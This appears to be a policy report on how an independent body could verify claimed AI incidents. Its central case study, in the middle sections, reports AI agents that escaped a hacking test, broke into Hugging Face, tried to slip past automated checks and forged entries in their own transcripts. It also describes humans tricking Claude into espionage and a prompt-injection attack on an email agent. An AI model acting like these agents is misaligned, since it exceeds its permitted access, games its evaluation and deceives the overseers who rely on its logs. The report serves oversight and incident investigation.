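# Designing an independent verifier for claimed AI incidents and AI emergencies

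## Claimed AI emergencies and the case for an independent check

A claimed AI emergency is an assertion, not yet independently checked, that an event involving artificial intelligence (AI) is serious enough to justify exceptional government powers. Some claims concern a rogue-AI event, in which an AI system does harm that neither its developer (the company that trained it) nor its operator intended. Others concern an AI-attributed attack, which someone says was carried out wholly or largely by an AI system, whether or not a person directed it. A verifier is a body that checks such claims, reports what the evidence supports, and has no share in the powers the claimant wants. Verification is difficult in large part because a government that believes it faces an emergency may decide within days, while a careful technical investigation can take months.

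Claimed AI incidents need an independent check because the first account tends to come from somebody with a stake in it. Unlike a train derailment, which reporters can photograph, an AI incident happens largely inside computers owned by private companies, and outsiders see only the effects, if anything. A victim has reason to blame a skilled attacker rather than its own poor security, a developer has reason to understate an accident, and a government that wants new powers has reason to exaggerate the danger.

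In July 2026, for example, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the incident on July 16 and OpenAI on July 21, according to Arnold and Llerena (2026) in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. The law professor Peter Salib said on a Lawfare podcast that OpenAI had not known what was happening until Hugging Face contacted it. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company was working with outside forensic specialists and had told law enforcement, but specialists who work for a victim can normally examine only the victim's machines. Arnold and Llerena note that even after both disclosures, the public did not know how hard the test environment was to escape, what instructions and incentives the agents had, how long OpenAI took to notice, or whether any of the harm was continuing.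 Depending on the answers, the incident could be the result of a poorly secured test environment or something much more worrying.

### What there is to examine

Suppose a company trains a model and tests it overnight. By morning, an intruder has entered an electricity supplier's billing system and deleted the accounts of 200,000 customers. The supplier announces that a rogue AI attacked it. The AI company replies that a test went slightly wrong. The government asks for authority to shut down every large data center in the country.

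The model the company trained is a very large file of numbers, called weights, that determine how it responds to any input. Anyone who has a copy of the weights can run the model. The company can turn a running copy into an agent by connecting it to tools such as a browser or a command line and letting it act in a loop, in which it takes in the situation, picks an action, receives the result and picks again. The company can start thousands of agents from the same weights. Each agent's run leaves a transcript, which records its actions and, if the company keeps it, the reasoning the agent wrote out along the way. The data center also accumulates compute records, which cover which chips ran what, when and for whom, as well as power use and cloud bills.

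An investigator would want all of this. The transcript may contain the command that deleted the accounts and show whether a person had earlier given an instruction to delete them. Compute records help to establish how many agents were running that night and whether any still are. With the weights, investigators can run the model again under similar conditions and observe what it does. The electricity supplier has only its own server logs. These might show an intruder working fast and without breaks, but that could be an agent acting unprompted, an agent under orders, or a criminal using an ordinary script. The company has nearly all the evidence, and could lose or alter some of it before anybody else looks.

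### What a declaration unlocks

Emergency powers are legal authority that a government has only while a declared emergency lasts. In the United States, the president can declare a national emergency under the National Emergencies Act of 1976 without anyone's prior agreement. The declaration has little effect beyond making available powers that Congress has written into many other statutes, and the president must name the ones he intends to use. One statute lets him freeze property and block transactions in which foreigners have an interest, if the threat comes in substantial part from abroad. Another lets him close radio stations or put them under government control. The 1976 Act does not define an emergency or require anyone outside the executive branch to confirm the facts beforehand, though Congress and the courts can intervene later.

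On December 2, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders told the Senate that "in my view AI is a national emergency". The speech changed no law, because only the president can formally declare a national emergency (Gioino, 2026, *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*). No vote followed, and Sanders's bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence had not moved since it reached the Senate Commerce Committee in September.

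A verifier would have had nothing to check in Sanders's speech, which described a trend and its dangers for jobs, privacy and democracy. *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026) quotes him allowing that the experts' fears may be "misplaced" and adding that he would "rather be safe than sorry". That view doesn't depend on any particular event, whereas the claim that agents deleted 200,000 accounts on a particular night is either true or false. Politicians use the word "emergency" for both trends and specific events, and a president who adopted Sanders's wording could sign a declaration without citing any event.

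A government does not always need an emergency declaration to intervene. In June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls, which are ordinary law, to force the developer Anthropic to pull its most advanced models from public availability, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. A verifier's findings would matter for such interventions too.

### Pretext and denial

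One reason to want an independent check is that somebody may use an AI event, real or not, to gain powers that it does not call for. In February 1933 a real fire gutted the chamber of the German parliament, and Hitler's government presented it as the start of a communist uprising and suspended civil liberties the next day. In August 1964 the Johnson administration told Congress that North Vietnamese boats had attacked American destroyers twice in the Gulf of Tonkin, and Congress authorized the use of force three days after the second reported attack. A historian at the National Security Agency later concluded that the second attack never happened, in a study the agency declassified in 2005. Some officials probably believed the first reports, so a claim that nobody can check in time can serve as a pretext even when the people making it believe it.

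An AI event would suit the purpose well because the evidence is out of sight and few people could interpret it. The public is also ready to believe in one. A Politico poll that Giella cites found that about two in three Americans saw at least a "moderate" risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Staging an event need not be hard, since a person with access to a capable model can tell an agent to break into something and then delete the instruction. This is a worry about what could happen. The Hugging Face breach was real, and wanting to intervene after it is not evidence of bad faith. Lawfare describes a bill that would require AI systems to have a technical means of shutdown, with penalties of up to $20 million a day, and quotes its sponsor, Representative Ted Lieu, as arguing that the government needs clear authority to shut down rogue models. The bill may well be good law, but its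 use would still depend on someone's word that a model had gone rogue.

The opposite worry is that people who know about a real emergency deny it or keep quiet. Developers have obvious reasons to play an incident down, and the law may not require them to report it. California, New York and Illinois require developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents", which all three states define the same way. In Arnold and Llerena's analysis, three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such behavior, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. They thought it unclear whether the Hugging Face breach met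 all of those conditions, so OpenAI arguably had no duty to report it. They also noted that the duty to report depends on whether a model was being deceptive, which often nobody can tell until someone has investigated. Nobody is hurt in the billing example, so the company might not have to report it to the state.

Companies sometimes disclose incidents voluntarily. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website in May and August, and that it had reported the episode to the government itself (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). But Arnold and Llerena, of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), warn that under a voluntary system, companies that offer information face more scrutiny than those that cooperate less. Commenting on an expert panel about recent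 containment failures, Arnold said that voluntary reports "have proven insufficient", according to LawAI.

Disclosure does not end the suspicion either. CyberScoop reported that Senator Josh Hawley accused OpenAI of withholding important details from the technical report it released in late August. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* quotes a Reuters report in which unnamed people described further episodes inside the company. Without the records, outsiders have little means of finding out whether these accusations are fair. Governments can also have reasons to stay silent, for instance when one of their own agencies was operating the model.

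### Confirming a false claim, rejecting a true one

A verifier can confirm a false claim or reject a true one. In the billing example, it might report that the agents acted on their own when an angry engineer had told them to delete the accounts. The country's data centers would then be shut down to stop a danger that arresting the engineer would have ended. Or the verifier might reject a real emergency by accepting the company's story of a small mishap while copies of the same agent are at work inside other electricity suppliers.

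If the verifier demands more proof from the same body of evidence before it confirms a claim, it will endorse fewer false claims but miss more true ones. Only better evidence reduces both errors together, which is why access to records and models matters so much.

Because real emergencies are rare, even a fairly accurate verifier can confirm many false claims. Suppose, for illustration, that a verifier receives 100 claims, of which 10 are true, and correctly judges 90% of the true claims and 90% of the false ones. It confirms 9 true claims and 9 false ones, so half of its confirmations are wrong, and it dismisses one real emergency. The actual share of true claims is unknown and would change as people respond to the verifier. A reputation for confirming easily will attract invented claims, while developers will find it safer to hide problems if the verifier is known to reject claims easily.

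How confident a government should be before acting depends on what it proposes to do. Let F be the harm from acting on a false claim, T the harm from ignoring a true one, and p the probability that the claim is true. Acting does less expected harm than waiting when p is greater than F/(F + T). For a request to switch off one model for two days, F may be a ninth of T, and a probability of just over 10 percent would justify it. For open-ended control of communications, F is enormous and 10 percent is far too low. The formula is crude, since nobody can put a reliable figure on the loss of civil liberties, but it suggests that the verifier should estimate p and somebody accountable to voters should weigh F against T. Delay by the verifier also has consequences, because officials will act on whatever they already believe until it reports.

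### Whether any US agency could do it now

Arnold and Llerena wrote in *The Guardian* in September 2026 that "no government agency has both the mandate and expertise" to establish what technically happened in the Hugging Face breach and how OpenAI behaved. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* quotes the article at length. As far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident had done so at OpenAI's discretion. They wanted Congress to create a federal investigator. Their statement is about one incident, but it would probably apply to the next intrusion of the same kind, because the obstacle they describe lies in the agencies and has little to do with the particular breach.

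Some public officials already have part of the necessary mandate. Whitford (2026), in *US states' scrutiny of OpenAI follows mounting concerns over Hugging Face hack*, reported in August that fifteen Republican state attorneys general had opened an inquiry into the breach. Hawley began a Senate investigation in September. Attorneys general and Senate committees can demand documents, but their offices don't normally read thousands of agent transcripts or rerun models.

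Expertise is thin where one would look for it first. The Commerce Department's testing center for AI, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is tiny, lacks a permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) revealed that its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, which also raises doubts about its independence. In response to the AI and cybersecurity order that President Trump signed in June, the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, complained that staff cuts had already wiped out decades of in-house expertise on cyber threats. The order did not compel companies to share information about their latest models, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*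 (2026).

The administration has done a good deal since September, nearly all of it voluntary. On September 29 it issued another executive order and an industry accord, and the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Six firms signed the accord, which covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump has called it "morally binding".

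In October a new White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told developers to disclose incidents immediately. Its charter, adopted on October 15, gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, adds that the meeting discussed no new laws or rules, and that Emil Michael, a defense undersecretary, is to build a system for developers to report breaches and other problems. A day later three federal agencies published incident-response practices, which are also voluntary, according to Hoefer. One of those agencies, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, has been absent from public discussion of the task force. Without it, the group could have trouble working with operators of critical infrastructure, such as the electricity supplier in the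 example, according to experts who spoke to Geller for *As the White House touts its AI task force* (2026). On December 3 the task force and company leaders agreed on deadlines for four goals of the accord, including hiring external safety auditors by the end of the month. The accord remains nonbinding, according to a Semafor report in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

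So Arnold and Llerena's judgment still appears to hold in early December 2026, although the government now expects to hear about incidents and may soon have a working channel for reports. Those reports would still be the developers' own accounts, and none of these steps appears to give an agency with the necessary skills the power to demand the transcripts behind them. The reports would also go to officials who serve the president, the one person who can declare a national emergency. If those officials alone hold the reports, they could overstate or conceal an incident, and the public would have no independent account to compare with theirs.

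## The 2026 outside investigation of OpenAI's agents

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI gave three outside researchers access to records of the agents that had broken into Hugging Face, and they read the transcripts in bulk. Two of them work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their methods and findings. Their investigation is the most detailed test so far of whether outsiders can establish what a company's agents did.

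### From an unknown attacker to OpenAI's admission

Hugging Face shut the intruders out on July 13 and disclosed the intrusion on July 16. It could tell that the intruders were autonomous agents, but wrote that the language model behind them was "still not known" (quoted in Scientific American).

On July 17 OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems. Staff linked the activity to a hacking test, and on July 20 they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in, and that the name of an OpenAI server had come up in its own investigation. This account comes from OpenAI's technical report, published the same day as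 the outside one. If it is accurate, Peter Salib's remark that OpenAI knew nothing until Hugging Face contacted it is not quite right, since OpenAI's own alarm started the search. Connecting the agents to the breach still required comparing records from both companies, and a verifier would need both sets too.

On July 21 OpenAI admitted responsibility for what it called an "unprecedented cyber incident", according to NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*.

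OpenAI had missed earlier signs. Agents had been leaving each other notes on an internal server since May. On June 27 an alert led staff to a hacking test in which agents were using that server as a message board, and the staff on call advised that the test could continue. On July 5, after the agents' traffic had taken the server down, responders discovered that someone had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of the server and resumed its hacking tests on July 7. The next day, agents set up the message board from which they attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

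The July 21 announcement gave only a basic overview, and within days AI executives were demanding more information (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's Greg Brockman said the company was still trying to understand everything that had happened. On July 28, METR published a proposal for how outsiders could investigate agents' behavior after such an incident. It had an agreement with OpenAI the next day.

### The terms

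The agreement limited the investigators to seven questions about the agents' behavior. Six had close counterparts in METR's proposal. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the hacking test itself had encouraged the misconduct.

OpenAI also set the period the investigation covered, June 26 to July 13. It said that a model first gained administrator control of the server on June 26 and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on July 13. The investigators could not check whether a model had gained control earlier. Nearly everything they read dated from July 7 or later, and they saw only one transcript from before OpenAI replaced the server on July 6.

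The investigation's scope left out three topics that METR had proposed: whether the incident belonged to a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behavior. The investigators also had no mandate to judge OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the security breach, or the company's own inquiry and planned repairs. The scope excluded the May activity and the events of July 19, when agents gained administrator control of a cluster of OpenAI's own research computers.

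OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published text, except for a high-level description of the scope and terms. It used this right mainly to protect trade secrets. The private version of the report contained more than 100 excerpts of the agents' raw reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the rest. They state at the top of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. Readers cannot check this themselves, but the investigators had seen the removed material.

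METR took no payment. It did accept free use of OpenAI's models to analyze the data, which it valued at about $400,000.

The three researchers worked at OpenAI's offices and spoke in some depth with nine of its staff. They could ask for data but could not search the company's systems themselves. They also could not query the internal research model that had done most of the hacking, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. OpenAI said its own researchers had lost access as well. Cutting off access to a dangerous model is a sensible precaution, but it prevented outsiders from rerunning the model to see whether it would behave the same way again.

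### Three visits

The investigators planned to spend two days on site. They started on the evening of July 29 with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected and about 150,000 entries from the agents' message board. They asked for more, and OpenAI supplied about 200 further transcripts and a full copy of the board, which arrived late on the last day. The full copy had some 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files, which together made up just over 70,000 distinct messages and files. In the draft they submitted on August 1, the investigators wrote that they could not draw confident conclusions, so a government that wanted an answer within three days would have received an inconclusive one.

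On August 3 they sent OpenAI a list of the records that would give them more assurance, and offered to go ahead without those records if the report could state clearly what was missing. OpenAI accepted, because assembling everything would have taken much longer, and invited them back for August 5 and 6.

On this second visit, the investigators estimated how much they were missing by drawing 100 messages at random from the board and looking for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could find the authors of only three of those among their transcripts, which by then numbered about 285. OpenAI repeated the exercise on roughly 300 messages about the attack and traced a quarter of them. The investigators had therefore been working with a minority of the relevant activity, and in their second draft, on August 7, they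 warned that they might have missed important events. On August 12, OpenAI confirmed the shortfall and invited them back again.

For the third visit, on August 15 and 16, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts. The investigators already had some of these, and the two sets together contained about 1,300. OpenAI had chosen the earlier set by searching for signs of the intrusion. This time it used a simple text search for any agent that had interacted with the message board, a rule that outsiders could understand and assess. The investigators repeated their test on a new sample of 100 messages and traced 93 to the exact action that had produced them and six more to a likely author.

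The investigators learned several things from the larger set that a report published after their second visit would have missed. After that visit, they were still very unsure how sophisticated the agents' coordination was. With the larger set, they could see who had written and read which messages, and could put the agents' joint projects in order. They had thought "PHASEONE", which appeared all over the board, was a stage of some project, but learned that it usually referred to an agent that was handing out hundreds of assignments. They also discovered that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts, which an earlier search for deception had not detected.

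The investigators submitted their last full revision on August 19 and published a week later, after further rounds of comments and redactions from OpenAI. By then, four weeks had passed since the agreement and more than six since the attack ended.

### What they found

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a piece of software through one specified flaw and bring back a hidden string of text, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart. About 1,200 found a way to communicate through a server meant for installing software. They created folders on it and used the folder names as messages. The table summarizes the answers to the seven questions.

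| Agreed question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Which models took part? | The internal research model ran about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI did not intend to release it. GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model with its hacking filters switched off for the test, ran about 5%. |
| What instructions did the agents have? | To solve ExploitGym tasks using only the specified flaw. On the board they also received requests and assignments from other agents. |
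| What happened, in order? | Agents opened the main board on July 8, found Hugging Face credentials on July 10 and broke in on July 11. Most stopped running early on July 12, for reasons the investigators could not determine. |
| How did the agents reason? | Many recognized that the attack was out of bounds. They joined to help other agents and to learn how the test was scored. |
| Did they conceal their actions? | They often tried to get past automated checks. The searches found few signs of attempts to deceive people. |
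| Did they work together? | Yes. They exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents joined the attack. |
| Did the test contribute? | Yes. By its makers' estimate, 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be broken through the specified flaw, which pushed agents toward cheating. |

Whether a person instructed the agents to attack matters most for deciding if this was a rogue-AI event. The investigators found no sign that anyone had ordered an attack on Hugging Face, and the test's rules prohibited agents from straying from the specified flaw. One OpenAI researcher said that agents had learned in training to collaborate in some settings, which might explain why they followed one another's requests so readily. The investigators could not pursue this under their agreement.

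According to Wijk and colleagues, within hours of finding each other the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task. But they expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained by the wrong route, and they broke into Hugging Face mainly for clues about how that scorer worked. OpenAI had not set up any such check, so the agents could have submitted their flags and passed. This account of the motive was new. Press reports had commonly described the break-in as an attempt to cheat on the test, and OpenAI writes that the agents inferred Hugging Face might hold solutions to their tasks.

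The investigators also looked for agents that had tried to warn a human. They found none, though between three and six had considered it.

OpenAI's parallel report covers a longer period, from the first notes in May to the takeover of its own computers on July 19, and includes a plan for preventing a repeat. The company had the security firm CrowdStrike help validate its key findings. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, pointed out that the report left out the exact prompt OpenAI had given the agents and the disturbing examples of their messages that its staff had shown at the Black Hat security conference in early August. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, thought that OpenAI had mostly confirmed what people already knew and found the outside report far more alarming.

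The two accounts agree on the main events but differ on some details. For example, OpenAI counts 14 exposed credentials that an agent found on July 10, while Wijk and colleagues mention two working ones. They may have counted different things, but nobody was responsible for reconciling the accounts. OpenAI reviewed the outside report before publication, but the investigators did not see OpenAI's report and had no mandate to confirm its claims.

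### Gaps, false entries and unreliable assistants

Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is incomplete. They estimate that the agents in their final set wrote well over 95% of the messages on the main board, but that the transcripts capture only slightly over 90% of those agents' activity there. Some transcripts end early, and others have gaps where a technical reset erased the most recent activity. Agents also exchanged some files through outside services, but the investigators believe these carried a small minority of the traffic.

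OpenAI made the copy of the message board on July 20, a day after agents had taken control of the machines that held the board. By then the agents could probably have deleted or altered messages. The investigators thought this unlikely because the agents had little reason to do it, but the investigators had no records from July 19 to check against.

At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the set, contain false entries that show one command where the agent had secretly run another. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious experiments, such as a command that should have printed "REAL" but printed "SPOOFTEST". A successful forgery might leave no trace, but the investigators argue that agents capable of one would probably also have left some half-successful attempts, and they found none. This inference is reasonable, but it depends on searches that had already missed some of the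 crude cases.

The investigators' biggest reservation is that they relied on AI agents to read most of the material. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (words or pieces of words), far more than three people could read in six days. The agents, which ran GPT-5.6 Sol, produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, but the investigators call them "often unreliable". One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators did not notice some of the errors for a while and expect that others remain. They ran twelve searches for particular kinds of behavior across the full set of transcripts, but did not have time to absorb much of the analysis from three of them.

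GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models in the attack. It tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-looking label, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis agent, asked to review the case, suggested that the first had, if anything, judged the agent too harshly. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Cotra says the researchers do not believe the model deceived them but cannot confirm this, and Greenblatt half-jokingly calls the exercise a "slop-vestigation". The investigators say they could not have done the work in the time available without AI, which is surely true, but that does not explain why they had to use a model involved in the attack. A verifier that could use another developer's model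 would at least avoid that problem.

These weaknesses affect some findings more than others. The number of agents on the board comes from a plain text search, and the random samples support it. The figure of 700 attackers depends on what GPT-5.6 Sol counted as taking part. The findings about what the agents wanted and whether they tried to fool people are less well supported, because the investigators mostly read passages that the model had picked out.

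Some points rest on OpenAI's word alone. The company attested that the transcripts were unredacted, that replacing the server on July 6 had erased the earlier message board, and that no critical step in the incident took place between June 26 and July 6. The investigators saw no evidence of redaction, but they could not have verified the other two claims from the data they had.

### The dispute over scope

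Critics complained that OpenAI had set the investigation's scope too narrowly. Their complaint gained support less than two weeks after publication, when news broke that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German wiki. The European Commission confirmed receiving an incident report from OpenAI about the hijacking but would not say when it had received it, according to Fortune (2026). Representative Pat Ryan said that he and a colleague had asked OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach whether it knew of similar cases, and that it had refused to answer.

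Independent researchers later found close to 30 edits that agents had made between May and July on a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher, and more than 100 messages on simple text-sharing sites. Fortune (2026) concluded that the rogue behavior was more widespread than people had believed. Using only public web pages, these researchers made progress on whether the incident belonged to a broader pattern. That question was one of the topics missing from METR's agreement, so the investigators inside OpenAI had no mandate to examine it.

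The exclusion of training also matters, because a fault in training could reappear in later models. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI's own inquiry found evidence that its training may inadvertently have played a part. Training's role is arguably the most important thing to know about the incident, and the public has only the company's account of it.

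Others objected to OpenAI's control over the text, and some said a report could not be independent if its subject had the right to redact it. Companies reply that outsiders might expose trade secrets. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research nonprofit, finds this unconvincing. In remarks that the institute has republished, she argues that outsiders could examine AI systems because they already examine nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also care about intellectual property.

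The redactions probably harmed the report less than the choice of questions did. The unredacted material was unflattering to OpenAI, and the company twice brought the investigators back when it could have accepted a less thorough report. It also repeated their test of the transcripts and confirmed that most of the relevant activity was missing. But extra data from July 7 to 13 could not show what agents had done in May or on July 19.

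The investigators answer that early access is worthwhile even on these terms. They call the exercise an "excellent precedent" and credit OpenAI with being forthcoming while its own inquiry was still under way. Wijk and colleagues also admit that some of their drafting and redaction decisions were affected by the concern that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outside investigators again, though they stand by their substantive conclusions.

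This candid admission is worrying because an investigator who needs the company's goodwill for the next case has a reason to soften its findings in this one. A body with the power to subpoena records would not have that reason. Still, without the voluntary arrangement, the public would have had only OpenAI's account, including its more innocent version of the motive. OpenAI had already admitted responsibility before it gave outside investigators access. A developer that denied any involvement would have much less reason to open its records, and METR could not have forced it to. Cotra does not think goodwill is enough, and told Axios that the industry needs rules "that are enforced uniformly and fairly".

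## What an emergency claim asserts and how each part can be tested

Suppose the electricity supplier in the earlier example announces that a rogue AI deleted its customers' accounts, and the government asks for power to shut down data centers. Between them, they are asserting six things:

1. The event happened.
2. An AI system took part.
3. It was this model.
4. No person directed it.
5. The danger continues.
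6. Ordinary powers cannot contain it.

Different people hold the evidence for different propositions, and a verifier can settle some propositions weeks before others. If it gave a single verdict on the whole claim, it would have to wait until it had settled the last one.

### Evidence for and against each proposition

The supplier can check within hours whether the event happened by comparing its customer database with the previous night's backup. If the accounts are intact, or disappeared a week before the test, the claim fails. The verifier should also check that nobody has exaggerated the event. In June 2026 the Associated Press reported that Anthropic's Mythos model had found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, and people soon asked how anyone knew that Mythos hadn't hacked the National Security Agency (NSA). Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* reports cyber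 analyst Shoshanna Cox's reply that those systems have no connection to the internet, so the model couldn't have broken into them remotely.

The supplier's logs can also contain signs that an AI system took part. An agent reads error messages and changes its approach, while an ordinary script mostly repeats a fixed sequence. Hugging Face recognized its intruders as autonomous agents within days. Refuting a claim of AI involvement is much harder unless the claimant names a system. An agency can check in an evening whether its own AI tool had access to the equipment that failed, but nobody can prove that no AI anywhere played a part.

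To identify the model, investigators normally need the developer's records, which they can match with the victim's by time and content. In the Hugging Face case, this took about a week from the end of the attack, with OpenAI already searching. A developer can clear its model if complete records for the right hours show nothing. But if the weights are free to download, anyone could have run the model on their own machines, and the developer would have no record of it. Querying the model afterwards is a poor substitute for records. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) warns that providers update models silently, so an outsider may query a different model from the one that did the damage.

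A single order in a transcript refutes the proposition that no person directed the agents, and an investigator might find one in an hour. Confirming the proposition means searching a nearly complete set of records and finding no such order, which took Wijk and colleagues three weeks with OpenAI's cooperation. The person could also be an outsider. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) cites security testers who got Microsoft's 365 Copilot agent to reveal a user's sensitive information by putting malicious instructions in an email. A real attack of this kind would count as a rogue-AI event because neither the developer nor the user intended the leak, but a person would still have directed it, and the police could look for that person.

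Monitoring staff who see an agent still issuing commands can confirm within minutes that the danger continues. To show that it has ended, they need a full count of running agents, a check that stolen passwords no longer work, and some assurance that nobody has copied the weights elsewhere. Their finding also goes out of date quickly. An all-clear from Hugging Face on July 13 would not have covered the agents' takeover of OpenAI's own research computers six days later.

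The claim that ordinary powers cannot contain the danger is partly a legal one. Engineers can list the steps that would stop the agents, such as closing accounts or powering down one cluster, and lawyers can probably work out within a day or two who already has the authority to order them. The claim is false if the developer is able and willing to take those steps. It has real support if somebody has tried them and the agents are still running on machines that no one can lawfully reach.

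### Why one answer does not settle the next

Ezell and colleagues mention an agent with remote access to a user's computer that made unintended changes and left the machine unusable. An AI system did the damage without anyone asking for it, but there was nothing left to contain. Conversely, if a criminal directs every step of an attack that is still spreading, the emergency is real even though the fourth proposition is false.

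The full claim is also less likely than any of its parts. Suppose a verifier gives the first proposition a 90% probability, and gives each later one 90% assuming the earlier ones are true. The probability that all six are true is then 0.9⁶, or about 53%. An official who hears "90% confident" six times could easily think the full claim is much more likely than that.

Some powers can be justified without establishing all six propositions. To justify disconnecting a computer that is attacking a hospital, a government needs to know that the attack is real and continuing, but it hardly matters whether an AI or a person is behind it. To justify shutting down every copy of a model, the government also needs to establish the second and third propositions. The verifier should therefore ask what powers the claimant wants before deciding which propositions to test first.

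### Rival explanations

A human operator, a software fault, a misconfigured test or a fabrication could each leave evidence that looks like the work of a rogue AI.

To rule out a human operator, investigators need the agent's instructions, the login records of everyone who had access to it, and any outside content it read. Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep activity logs, system documentation and details of the agent's tools, and to give them to investigators on request. They sort possible causes into faults in how the developer built the agent, the conditions it was working in, and errors in its reasoning. This checklist is useful because investigators who follow it will look for a misleading instruction or a broken tool before concluding that the model itself is dangerous.

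Engineers can test for a software fault by finding out what changed just before the failure. If undoing the change restores service, or making the same change on a spare system reproduces the failure, they don't need to assume an intruder to explain it. They may still have to find out which person or AI system wrote the faulty code.

A misconfigured test contributed to the Hugging Face incident. According to Straight Arrow, OpenAI had told the model to "pursue advanced exploitation using complex attack paths", and security experts thought it might not have escaped without a vulnerability in the test environment. Johannes Klingebiel, a media researcher, objected that saying the AI "went rogue" moved the blame from the company to the model. He has a point, but an incident can involve both a bad test and a rogue AI, and nobody seems to have told the agents to attack Hugging Face. When the test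 setup explains most of an incident, there is good reason to stop that company's tests but much less reason to shut down anyone else's data center.

Fabrication is easiest to detect when parties with opposing interests hold separate records. Someone who fabricated the attack on the electricity supplier would have to make the supplier's logs match those of the AI company and the network between them. This check isn't possible if one party holds all the records.

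An investigator's access determines how many of these explanations they can exclude. Dehghantanha and Homayoun illustrate this with an imagined AI assistant that steers a financial firm's clients toward a fraudulent product. The cause could be poisoned training data, a corrupted document store, a hidden instruction, a model update or weak controls on transactions. The firm can read the logs and prompts but cannot inspect the model. The model's provider can test whether bad training data caused the behavior. A regulator who sees only the outputs must infer the cause from them, with much less confidence.

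### The 2025 espionage campaign

Anthropic announced in November 2025 that hackers had used its Claude model to attack about 30 organizations and that a handful of the intrusions had succeeded. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group and estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. Anthropic based this estimate on the volume and pace of requests, which reached several operations per second. It called the campaign the first documented cyberattack "largely executed without human intervention at scale".

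By the company's own account, people directed the attack. They chose the targets, persuaded Claude that it was doing defensive testing for a security firm, approved the move from scouting to breaking in, and decided what to steal. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours while a person worked for two to ten minutes. The percentage measures labor, and people can direct an attack while doing little of the labor.

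Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, was more measured in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. He said the operation was not fully automatic and that people had built the software framework that ran Claude, which was the hardest part. He also said the hackers mostly kept office hours and took weekends off. Klein took this schedule as a sign of a Chinese state group, but it also suggests human direction, since an unsupervised agent would have no reason to stop outside working hours.

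Outside researchers complained that they could check very little of this. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, pointed out that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, which are traces such as internet addresses or malicious files that other organizations can look for in their own logs. Klein replied that the company had shared them privately. Jen Easterly, who used to run the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attack but wanted to know how often people had intervened, where the model had failed, and which tasks standard tools could have done.

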